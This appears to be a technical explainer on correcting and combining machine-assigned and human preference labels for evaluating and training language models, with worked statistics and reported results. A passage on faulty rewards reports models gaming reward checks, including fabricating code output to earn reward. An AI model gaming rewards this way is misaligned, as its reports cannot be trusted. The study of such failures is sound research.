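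To see what the judge contributes, count each human label as 1 for A and 0 for B. These labels have a variance of 0.54 × 0.46 = 0.248. With λ = 1, the variance that matters is that of the difference between the human label and the judge's, which is 0 when they agree and 1 or −1 when they don't. If they disagree on 20% of the audited pairs, this variance is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196. Dividing 0.248 by 0.196 gives 1.26, so the 200 human labels are now worth about 253. (This ignores the sampling error in the 20,000 pairs, which is small.)

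The best λ depends on how closely the judge's choices track people's. On the audited pairs, the judge picked A 60% of the time and people picked A 54% of the time. Both picked A on 47% of pairs, only the judge did on 13%, and only people did on 7%. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on only 0.54 × 0.60 = 32.4%. The excess, 0.146, is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of the judge's labels gives the best λ, 0.146 / 0.24 = 0.61. The estimate becomes 54 + 0.61 × 2 = 55.2%, and the variance falls to 0.248 − 0.146² / 0.24 = 0.160. The 200 human labels now give the same precision as 1.56 times as many, or about 311, would give on their own.

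| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62% | 0.3 points, plus the bias | – |
| People alone | 54% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 56% | 3.1 points | 253 |
| Correction with λ = 0.61 | 55.2% | 2.8 points | 311 |

The judge's own figure looks precise but is probably 6 or 7 points too high. The best corrected estimate has a 95% interval of about 50% to 61%, so the developer still can't be sure that people prefer A. Another million verdicts from the judge would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 audited pairs.

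With a worse judge, the correction can do harm. If the judge disagreed with people on 30% of pairs, with the same 6-point bias, correcting with λ = 1 would make the 200 labels worth only 168. The best λ would be 0.4, which would make them worth about 237. But the developer has to estimate λ from the same small audit. Frankel and colleagues cite a proof by Mani and colleagues (2025) that a correction tuned this way can be worse than the human labels alone, unless the judge's labels correlate strongly enough with people's, given the size of the audit.

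### Corrections that assume too much

Developers sometimes skip the audit and correct for a bias they expect, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that this can make the judge less accurate. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human quality scores, people also scored longer summaries higher (the correlation was 0.79), and correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. On Nectar, whose rankings come from GPT-4, the same correction reduced the share of the top two answers that the judge found from 0.58 to 0.52. The correction helped on LLMBar, where people didn't favour longer answers. A developer needs some trusted labels for the task to know which of these situations applies.

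An audit also allows other corrections. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. In the example, the judge picked A on 87% of the pairs where people preferred A and on 28% of those where people preferred B. If people prefer A on a share p of the pool, a judge with these rates should pick A on a share 0.87p + 0.28(1 − p). Setting this equal to 62% gives a p of about 57%, close to the other corrected estimates. This calculation assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on every kind of pair, but the paper offers an extension with separate rates for different parts of the data.

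### A limit on the savings

Frankel and colleagues report that *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves a limit on what any unbiased correction can achieve. If a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, such a correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many pseudo-labels are available.

A simple example shows why the limit is plausible. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a judge grades those answers with the same accuracy. The most useful judge with that accuracy would reject all of the 10% of answers that are wrong, along with another 10% that are correct, so half of its rejections would be mistaken. By the same calculation as in the audit, each trusted label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge, and this figure rises towards 2 as both accuracies approach 100%.

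The limit matters most for developers of the most capable models, who may have no judge more accurate than the model they want to test. It doesn't apply to a judge clearly more accurate than the model, and it doesn't cover corrections that accept some bias.

### The same correction during training

A model learns in small steps, and the gradient is the list of numbers that determines the direction and size of each step. PP-SSL, which Shoham and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the audit's correction to the gradient. According to Frankel and colleagues, each step has three ingredients: the gradient G_h from the human labels on some seed pairs, the gradient G_m from the machine's labels on the same seed pairs, and the gradient G_pool from the machine's labels on pairs in the pool. PP-SSL combines them as

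G = G_h + λ(G_pool − G_m)

Suppose the reward model estimates a 70% chance that response a in a preference pair is better than response b. A human label for a raises that probability with a training signal of size 0.3, and a machine label for b lowers it with a signal of size 0.7. Both signals adjust the same combination of the model's weights, so they differ only in sign and size. PP-SSL compares the two on the seed pairs to measure how far the machine's labels shift the model's updates from those the human labels would produce.

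The combined gradient is correct on average, but it varies from one batch of seed pairs to the next. Let V_h be the variance of the gradient from a single human label, V_m the variance from a single machine label, and C the covariance between them. With n seed pairs and N pool pairs, the lowest variance that any unbiased combination can reach is

S/n + C² / ((N + n)V_m), where S = V_h − C²/V_m

The second term disappears as the pool grows, but the first, S/n, depends on the number of seed pairs, n, and not on the size of the pool. S is the variation in the human gradients that the machine's gradients can't predict, which was 0.160 in the audit example. Frankel and colleagues call S/n a variance floor. Halving it takes twice as many human labels or a machine whose labels track people's more closely.

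### Accepting some bias to reduce the variance

ABC-Align, Frankel and colleagues' own method, gets below this floor by giving up the requirement that the gradient be correct on average. It gives the human gradient a weight a, which can be less than 1:

G = a × G_h + b × G_pool + (1 − a − b) × G_m

Setting a = 1 gives PP-SSL. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 trains on the machine's labels alone. If B is the size of the machine's bias, the expected squared error of the combined gradient is

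(1 − a)²B² + [(1 − a − b)²V_m + a²V_h + 2a(1 − a − b)C] / n + b²V_m / N

The first term is the squared bias, which depends only on a. The other two are the variance from the seed pairs and from the pool. For a very large pool, the best weights are

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

b = (1 − a) + a × C/V_m

With these weights the error is a × S/n, which is below the floor whenever a is less than 1. Rearranging the formula shows that the result is a weighted average of the best unbiased gradient, with weight a, and the machine's uncorrected gradient from the pool, with weight 1 − a.

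For the audit, B is 0.06 and S/n is 0.0008, so the same formula gives an a of 0.0036 / 0.0044, or about 0.82. The estimate is 0.82 × 55.2 + 0.18 × 62 = 56.4%, with a typical error of 2.6 points instead of 2.8. The improvement is small because a bias of 6 points is large compared with the noise in the audit. If the bias were only 1 point, a would fall to 0.11 and the typical error to about 1 point, well below what an unbiased correction could reach.

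The developer doesn't know B and has to estimate it from the same scarce human labels. The audit's estimate of 6 points has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the true bias could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 12 points, and the best a anywhere from 0 to 0.95.

ABC-Align adjusts a and b at every training step. A biased gradient can be short without being accurate, so the method can't just choose the weights that give the shortest gradient. It subtracts a term for this effect, which it estimates by splitting each batch of seed pairs in half and comparing the halves. Frankel and colleagues prove that the gap between the average error over T steps and that of the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Some bias remains as long as a stays below 1, but they describe a variant of the method that removes it gradually.

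### How well the training correction works

For reward models, Frankel and colleagues used Skywork's public dataset of 80,000 preference pairs. They kept the labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the training pairs and gave the rest machine labels. In the main experiments, they simulated the machine labels by flipping correct labels at random. With 1% of the labels kept and 20% of the machine labels wrong, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on the kept labels alone.

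Random flips are an easy test, though, because they are equally likely for every kind of response. A further experiment labelled the pool with real reward models, including some whose mistakes were concentrated on features such as length and formatting. The kept labels were 5% of the total. "Simple pooling" means mixing both kinds of label without correction.

| Source of machine labels | Agreement with held-back labels | Kept labels only | Simple pooling | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
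|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2 Large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align came first in every row, but two rows are odd. The untrained scorer agreed with the held-back labels no more often than a coin toss, so its labels contained no useful information about preferences. Frankel and colleagues explain that ABC-Align relies more on the human labels when the machine labels are this poor. That should give about 66%, the result for the human labels alone, yet ABC-Align reached 71%. The extra 5 points must come from something else, perhaps the unlabelled responses themselves or steadier training.

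In the other odd result, shown in the top row, the Llama model that labelled the pool agreed with the held-back labels 82% of the time, while the reward model trained with ABC-Align agreed only 76% of the time. A developer would have done better to use the Llama model directly. The experiment trained only the final scoring layer of the new reward model, which may have limited how much it could learn.

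ABC-Align also did best when Frankel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on UltraFeedback. With 5% of the labels kept, it reached 72%, compared with 69% for PP-SSL, 67% for simple pooling and 64% for training on the kept labels alone. Training on the kept labels alone reached only 68% even when 30% were kept. But the experiment involved no human judgements, because GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's labels and the machine labels were again produced by random flips. A reinforcement-learning experiment on school mathematics used an automatic answer checker as its trusted source. With 5% of the training prompts checked, the model trained with ABC-Align solved 72.1% of the test problems. PP-SSL was 1.5 to 2 points behind across the different shares of prompts checked.

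### Finding the labels that are probably wrong

A statistical correction leaves the wrong pseudo-labels in place and adjusts for them on average. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for individual labels that are probably wrong, so that people can replace them. It works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair.
2. Developers train a reward model on these labels. For each pair, they subtract the score of the labelled loser from the score of the labelled winner.
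3. They sort the pairs by this gap. A large positive gap means that the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned. A negative gap means that the reward model disagrees with the label even after training on it.
4. The sorted gaps fall steeply, level off, and then fall steeply again. If the first bend is at a gap of 2, the program reverses every label with a gap below −2 without asking anyone. People then label pairs starting from −2.
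5. Developers train a new reward model on the human labels and the more trustworthy machine labels, leaving out many of the doubtful ones. They usually count each human label four times, so that the machine labels don't swamp it. Then they repeat the process from step 2.

Xu and colleagues ran RLTHF on a random quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the whole dataset. On HH-RLHF, reward-model accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels to 89.6% after people labelled 6% of the dataset, or nearly 10,000 pairs. On TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after people labelled 7%. Compared with choosing the same number of pairs at random, RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR.

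The human labels helped little without the rest of the procedure. In a test with GPT-4o mini's labels on HH-RLHF, five full rounds raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. Accuracy reached only 75.7% without human labels, and 75.8% with human labels but without giving them extra weight or removing doubtful machine labels.

Xu and colleagues also trained chatbots on the finished labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each one with its starting version. On HH-RLHF, the chatbot trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2% of comparisons, rising to 52.5% when randomly placed human labels were added. The chatbot trained on RLTHF's labels won 58.1%, and the one trained entirely on human labels won 55.7%. Xu and colleagues suggest that RLTHF did better than full human labelling because it removes noisy labels.

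The researchers collected no new labels for these experiments and adapted the "human" answers from the datasets' existing ones. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as both the human answers and the correct answers throughout. This helps to explain how a method can reach 90% on a dataset whose original labels are so noisy. It also favours RLTHF, which looks for errors where a reward model's predictions conflict with the labels, because the correct answers were ones that a reward model could already fit easily.

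In defence of this step, Xu and colleagues report that a chatbot trained on the altered HH-RLHF labels won 55.7% of its comparisons, while one trained on the originals won 51.0%. So the changes probably fixed more labels than they spoiled. But producing them took the full set of human labels, so a project that has only 6% of those labels can't clean its data this way. The 6–7% figure is better read as the share of human labels that targeted labelling needs when the annotators are unusually consistent.

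The search can also miss systematic errors. If the language model always labels the longer answer as better, the reward model learns the same bias, and the resulting wrong labels get large positive gaps, which make them look like the safest labels in the dataset. Xu and colleagues do have people check some pairs with large positive gaps, but these checks cover less than 0.1% of the dataset and are meant only to detect a major mismatch.

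### A small verified set inside a very large one

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to find weak spots in a much larger collection. Skywork AI gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, whose existing labels were often machine-made and of uneven quality. Fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of the collection under a strict protocol. They could use search engines and language models but made the final decisions themselves.

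In each of eight rounds, the developers trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. For every pair the model got wrong, the program retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. For a pair the model got right with confidence p, the program retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a confidence of 60% led to four new pairs and 90% to one. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples. After these rounds, the developers processed the rest of the collection without people, using the trained reward models and the language models to decide which labels to keep.

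The result was 26 million curated pairs. Annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, which suggests a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than half a percent of the curated pairs. At the reported $0.10 to $0.70 per label, the total cost would be under $100,000.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. To find the source of the gain, Liu and colleagues compared several ways of curating data in the first round. Filtering by language models added 0.1 points to the average score, which could be chance, while human filtering added 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples added 0.9 points.

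The information and tools annotators had mattered as much as the number of annotators. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. With notes on what a good answer should contain, they raised it by 1.1 points, and with the full protocol and its tools, by 3.2. Each version used a different subset of the data, and the subsets differed by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. A developer with the budget for a few hundred labels may do better to buy fewer and give annotators the time and tools to check facts.

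### Choosing which pairs go to people

One way to choose which pairs people should label is to retrieve the neighbours of known errors. A more general approach is routing, in which a program assigns each pair to a person or a machine. Suppose a machine labels 10,000 pairs and is right on 95% of the 7,000 ordinary ones and 60% of the 3,000 hard ones. It makes 1,550 mistakes. If people never make mistakes, having them relabel 1,000 pairs chosen at random corrects about 155 of these, while having them relabel 1,000 hard pairs corrects about 400.

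But people make mistakes too, often on the same pairs as machines. If people are right on only 75% of the hard pairs, 1,000 human labels there remove a net 150 mistakes instead of 400. A router should therefore send people the pairs where they are most likely to do better than the machine, which may not be the pairs where the machine is least accurate. When two responses are equally good, for example, a human label is as random as a machine's.

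Liu and colleagues' data give some idea of where people have the advantage. They had several kinds of annotator relabel the human-verified pairs and measured agreement with the original labels:

| Relabelled by | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
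| The same, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

Replacing a language model with an unaided person gained 6 points on objective pairs, such as factual questions, and 13 on subjective ones. By this measure, a router should send people the subjective pairs first. Skywork's annotators instead prioritised objective pairs with little controversy, because many of the others were too ambiguous to label. The measure also somewhat favours guided language models, since the original annotators had worked with similar tools and guidelines.

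Active learning chooses pairs by how informative a label would be for the model, whether or not a machine could supply it. The simplest rule is to ask people about the pairs where the reward model is least certain. If the model gives one response a 50% chance of being preferred, the label has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.09 at 90%, so labeling the less certain pair is usually more informative. But the model may be uncertain because people disagree about the pair, in which case one more label does little to reduce the uncertainty.

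Training several reward models on the same labels can help tell these cases apart. If all the models give a pair 50%, the responses are probably close in quality. If half give it 90% and half 10%, the models have learned different rules, and a human label would be evidence for one of them. Christiano and colleagues chose clips this way in their 2017 experiments. They called the method a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

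### Audits and the cases they represent

Prediction-powered inference is valid only for the population from which the audited cases came. Suppose all 200 audited pairs are answers to software questions, but half of the pool is letters. Suppose also that the judge overstates A's share by 6 points on software and understates it by 4 on letters. Its average bias is then 1 point, so its estimate of 62% should be corrected to 61%. The software audit gives 56% instead, and auditing more software questions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong number. Frankel and colleagues also assume in their proofs that the seed pairs and the pool are random draws from one source.

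Using human labels to correct errors conflicts with using them to measure bias, because the pairs most worth correcting are a poor sample for measuring it. Suppose a developer has people check 200 of 2,000 doubtful pairs and 80 of 8,000 clear ones. They find 80 wrong labels among the doubtful pairs and 4 among the clear ones, so 84 of the 280 checked labels are wrong, or 30%. But each doubtful pair checked represents 10 pairs, and each clear one represents 100. The estimate for the full dataset is therefore 80 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 1,200 wrong labels out of 10,000, or 12%.

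Targeted human labels can also be used to estimate how often the machine-assigned labels are wrong, if people choose the pairs at random with known probabilities and every pair has some chance of selection. Neither RLTHF nor Skywork's pipeline meets this condition. RLTHF concentrates human labels at one end of its sorted list, and Skywork's annotators discarded pairs that they couldn't decide. Their human labels may improve a reward model a great deal, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate of the remaining machine-assigned labels. A developer who also wants that estimate could reserve part of the labeling budget, perhaps 200 labels, for pairs drawn at random from the whole pool.

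Even a random audit goes out of date when the population changes. In reinforcement learning, the model's responses shift as it trains, so a bias measured on last week's responses may not apply to this week's. In the mathematics experiment, ABC-Align therefore measured the bias again at every step, using fresh responses scored by both the answer checker and the machine. An answer checker can score new responses thousands of times a day, but human labellers would have to keep working for as long as training continues.

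## Do the errors in machine-assigned labels cancel out?

A probe that matches human labels 60% of the time disagrees with people on about 20,000 pairs in a pool of 50,000. Optimists treat these disagreements as random noise. If the mistakes fall evenly on all kinds of pairs, their effects on training mostly cancel while the effects of the correct labels add up, so a larger pool makes up for poor labels. Critics expect the probe to make systematic errors, such as consistently overrating long answers. A larger pool then contains more of the same mistake, and the model learns it more thoroughly.

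Label accuracy alone doesn't show whether errors will cancel out. Two labellers could each be right on 60% of a pool of pairs, half of them for software questions and half for letters. One is right on 60% of each half, while the other is right on 90% of the software pairs and 30% of the letter pairs. Given enough of the first labeller's pairs, a model can learn what people prefer in both. From the second labeller's pairs, it learns to write letters that people dislike, and more data makes this worse.

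### What 50,000 weak labels are worth if their errors are random

Suppose people choose the response that cites a source in 55% of pairs, a lead of 5 points over an even split. A labeller reports their choice correctly with probability p and reverses it otherwise. With p = 0.6, it picks the response with the source in 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 45% = 51% of pairs, so the lead shrinks to 1 point. In general, random errors multiply the lead by 2p − 1. As long as preferences are close to even, the random variation in each label stays about the same.

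The number of labels needed to detect a lead is proportional to 1 divided by the lead squared, so a lead one fifth the size takes 25 times as many labels. Labels of accuracy p shrink the lead to 2p − 1 times its size, so each carries about (2p − 1)² as much information as a correct label. At 60% accuracy that is 0.04, so 50,000 labels carry about as much information as 2,000 correct ones.

A theorem about DPO has the same scaling. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, consider n preference pairs whose labels flip at random with probability ε, and a simplified language model with d adjustable weights. For a version of DPO that corrects for the flips, their upper bound on the error is proportional to

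(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

Since ε = 1 − p, the first factor is 1/(2p − 1), and canceling it takes 1/(2p − 1)² times as many labels.

The figure of 2,000 is too low for HH-RLHF, because it treats every human label as correct. With 63% agreement between annotators and equally hard pairs, each annotator gives the majority's answer with probability q = 0.755, so 2q − 1 = 0.51. Let m be the probability that the probe gives the majority's answer. If the probe and the annotators err independently, their 60% agreement implies

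2 × 0.60 − 1 = (2m − 1)(2q − 1)

This gives 2m − 1 = 0.39, so the probe is right about 70% of the time. By the same rule, a probe label carries 0.39² = 0.15 of a correct label's information, and a human label carries 0.51² = 0.26. So one probe label is worth 0.59 human labels, and 50,000 are worth about 30,000. Both this figure and the 2,000 are rough calculations, not study results.

It would be surprising if a probe trained on 500 human labels could provide as much information as 30,000 of them. Either the pretrained model supplies the rest, or the errors aren't independent. Strictly, they can't be independent, because the probe applies the same weights to every pair. Training on a different 500 seed labels would change those weights, and many machine labels would change together. If the errors on any two pairs have a correlation of ρ, an average over n labels is only as precise as an average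 over n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels. With ρ at just 0.0005, 50,000 labels are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones.

The rule also overstates the value of weak labels when preferences are lopsided. If people choose one kind of response 95% of the time, a label with 60% accuracy carries less than 1% of a correct label's information, rather than the 4% that the rule gives.

### The measured exchange rate

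In the trial by Galatolo and Beloucif, direct DPO training overtook the probe at between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels for most models. With 5,000 human labels, direct training led by 21 to 47 percentage points. The optimistic estimate of 30,000 is at least 12 times the measured crossover point. The cruder estimate of 2,000 falls within the measured range, but it assumes error-free labels, and the human labels in the trial were noisy.

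Systematic errors would explain the shortfall, but so would DPO's sensitivity to noise. As the model improves, more of the pairs that dominate DPO's loss have wrong labels. *ROPO* (2024) proves that random flips at rate η change DPO's target preference probability from P to P + (1 − 2P)η. For example, an 80% preference becomes 56% when 40% of labels are wrong. The better response is still preferred, but by a margin that a model trained on limited data can easily miss.

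Galatolo and Beloucif also compared models trained on their 50,000 probe labels with models trained on 50,000 human labels, using four training algorithms. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the winning and losing responses widens, while IPO's is lowest at a gap of fixed size. KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad, and CPO also trains the model to imitate the winning responses. Each entry in the table gives the share of 500 HH-RLHF prompts on which an LLM judge preferred the model trained on probe labels, then the share on which it preferred the model trained on human labels. The rest were ties.

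| Model | DPO | IPO | CPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 32–66 | 85–14 | 35–48 | 38–49 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24–67 | 21–6 | 28–55 | 31–44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34–61 | 34–45 | 26–61 | 41–52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26–63 | 61–7 | 28–51 | 25–52 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 17–63 | 23–36 | 20–31 | 28–40 |

Probe labels fell short by 27 to 46 points with DPO but by only 11 to 27 with KTO, although the labels were the same in every column. The training algorithm therefore accounts for at least some of the shortfall. With DPO on HH-RLHF, probe labels hardly did better than labels assigned by coin toss, scoring between 3 points lower and 7 points higher.

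Some of Galatolo and Beloucif's results cast doubt on their conclusion that IPO tolerates noisy labels best. Across three datasets and five models, IPO did better with coin-toss labels than with probe labels in 12 of 15 cases. Tolerance of noise doesn't explain why meaningless labels would work better. All the algorithms shared most of their settings, and perhaps with these settings IPO damaged the model, and did more damage when the labels were consistent. The judge may also be unreliable. For Llama 3.2 3B with IPO, it rated the model trained on human labels higher, while human annotators preferred the one trained on probe labels by 76% to 19%. The KTO results are clearer evidence that the probe labels are informative, because KTO did better with them than with coin-toss labels in all 15 cases.

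### What each kind of error does under controlled conditions

Experiments that add random errors to labels mostly support the view that labeling errors cancel out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a reward model's training labels with random ones, which leaves about a quarter of all labels wrong. The model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered a DPO-trained model's win rate against Google's PaLM 2-L only from 83.0% to 79.6%.

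Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain when this should happen. They assume that the model's internal representations form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error after a limited amount of training stays near zero for any flip rate up to

½ − C × ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N)

N is the number of pairs, γ measures how tight the clusters are, and C is a constant. The square root is 0.11 for 500 pairs and 0.015 for 50,000, so the tolerable share of wrong labels approaches one half as the pool grows. The number of pairs needed rises sharply when the clusters are less distinct. This is a problem for probe labels because the activations for chosen and rejected responses overlap heavily.

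Systematic errors can do much more damage than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two language models by reinforcement learning on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a program to reward correct answers and made it err in chosen ways. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Denying the reward to correct answers in a particular format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid that format.

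Rewarding wrong answers was worse. When the program accepted answers that were merely close, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the models began their answers with that word and levelled off below the normal result. When the required word was "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero, because the models learned to write code and make up its output.

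The overall error rate didn't predict these outcomes. One pattern of errors led to collapse, while a similar pattern with a higher error rate led only to a plateau. Collapse could happen even when false rewards were very rare at the start, so an audit before training could easily miss them. The danger is probably greatest when a reward model scores new responses during reinforcement learning, because a fixed set of preference pairs gives the model being trained less opportunity to learn which mistakes earn a reward.

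*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports the same general pattern. It adds that random errors also lower the final result if the training budget is fixed.

### Length, self-confirmation and preference leakage

Machine labellers make systematic errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated single features of responses and compared the choices of reward models and LLM judges with people's. The models picked the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. For vague responses and responses full of jargon, the paper's measure of mismatch with human preferences exceeded 50%. In five strong reward models, *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found biases involving length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

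A preference for longer responses is an error only to the extent that people don't share it. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, the bias towards longer responses was 17.3% for LLM judges and 12.9% for people, so most of the judges' bias matched a human one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can redirect training towards another, because reward models rely on several misleading features at once.

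The evidence on the probe's error patterns is mixed. Galatolo and Beloucif found that its mistakes on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback were concentrated in pairs of responses with similar lengths, where they think the choice is most subjective. The most confident mistakes had no consistent pattern, which fits the view that errors cancel out. On Nectar, however, the mistakes involved differences in length.

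Repeated rounds can strengthen a systematic error, because the model's mistakes in one round become its training data in the next. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites an experiment in which political bias grew from round to round, and another in which self-rewarding training increased models' preference for their own output. The stability that Fu and colleagues proved for self-rewarding training doesn't prevent this, because the training can settle on a wrong answer. The expansion condition, where it holds, is a better reason to expect errors to cancel out.

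Some errors arise because the judging model is related to the model it judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of responses, then used the same three models to judge the students. The leakage score measures how far a judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score for a pair of judges is the mean of the two judges' excesses, each calculated for the judge's own student.

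| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The bias was large in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent in the third. It increased with the share of machine-written text in the training data and was stronger on subjective questions. The students learned by imitating responses, so the experiment doesn't directly measure errors in preference labels. The score also can't show which judge is closer to human judgment. Still, the finding weakens results that rely on related models for both training data and grading, as in *Spread Preference Annotation*.

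*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, an ICLR 2026 paper, reports that a biased judge can pass unintended traits to a model through preference labels alone, even when the responses are neutral.

### Can training correct for the errors?

Optimists reply that a developer who expects wrong labels can use a loss designed for them. *PORT* (2026) divides these methods into smoothing, which treats every label as uncertain; filtering, which discards doubtful pairs; and reweighting, which gives doubtful pairs less influence. If L is the DPO loss for the label as given and L′ the loss for the reversed label, smoothing for an error rate of ε uses

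(1 − ε)L + εL′

Galatolo and Beloucif tested smoothing on their smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, and compared the results with a model trained on 50,000 human labels. Without smoothing, the probe-trained model won 17% of comparisons and lost 63%. With ε = 0.4, it won 24.6% and lost 32.8%. They report this as a rise in combined wins and ties from 37% to 67.2%, but three quarters of the rise came from ties.

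In the experiments with PaLM 2-L, smoothed DPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every noise level. The formula suggests why. Suppose that one response is always better and 40% of the labels are wrong. Ordinary DPO then trains the model toward a 60% preference for the better response. Smoothing allows for the same errors a second time, which lowers the target to 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%. The model therefore changes less, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also what it can learn from correct ones.

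Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove the bias by subtracting the reversed loss:

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε)

With an error rate ε of 0.4, the corrected loss is 3L − 2L′, where L is the loss for the label as given and L′ is the loss for the opposite label. If 60% of labels are right, the average of this corrected loss exactly equals the loss for correct labels. On HH-RLHF and on film reviews, with errors added at random, DPO with this correction was more robust to noise than ordinary or smoothed DPO.

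But the correction assumes the same error rate for every pair, and it can amplify systematic errors when the rates differ. For the labeller that is right on 90% of software pairs and 30% of letters, the average uncorrected loss on letters is 0.3L + 0.7L′, where L is now the loss under the correct label and L′ the loss under the wrong one. This already favours the worse letter. With ε set to the overall 40%, the corrected loss averages −0.5L + 1.5L′, which favours the worse letter even more strongly.

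Robust losses can also reduce performance when labels are good. The method in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) did slightly worse than ordinary DPO at low noise and better at high noise.

Another reply is to have several models label each pair, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth only about 3.5 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

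More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of RewardBench pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Three such judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding open models to the group reduced the correlation but also lowered the majority vote's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of judging model.

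Fresh human labels between rounds are more promising, because they bring in information that the machine labellers don't have. Methods such as ABC-Align can use these labels to correct for the machine's current bias. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that large-scale training on self-generated rewards collapses without an outside check, and that a small amount of outside verification recovers most of the loss. The 2017 Pong experiment is consistent with this, since it failed when people gave all their comparisons at the start.

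### Measuring errors by type of case

A developer can settle the dispute for a particular dataset by having people check a random sample of the machine's labels, then calculating its error rate for each type of case. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes systematic errors that depend on topic, writing style or demographic group, so the developer could group cases by these. If the machine is right about equally often on every type, the optimistic calculation is reasonable. If it is right less than half the time on some type, more labels of that type will make the model worse.

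Whether an audit reveals systematic errors depends on how it groups the pairs. A labeller that always picks the longer response might score 60% on software and 60% on letters, so its errors would look random in an audit by topic. If the pairs were grouped by whether people preferred the longer or the shorter response, the same labeller would score 100% on the first group and zero on the second.

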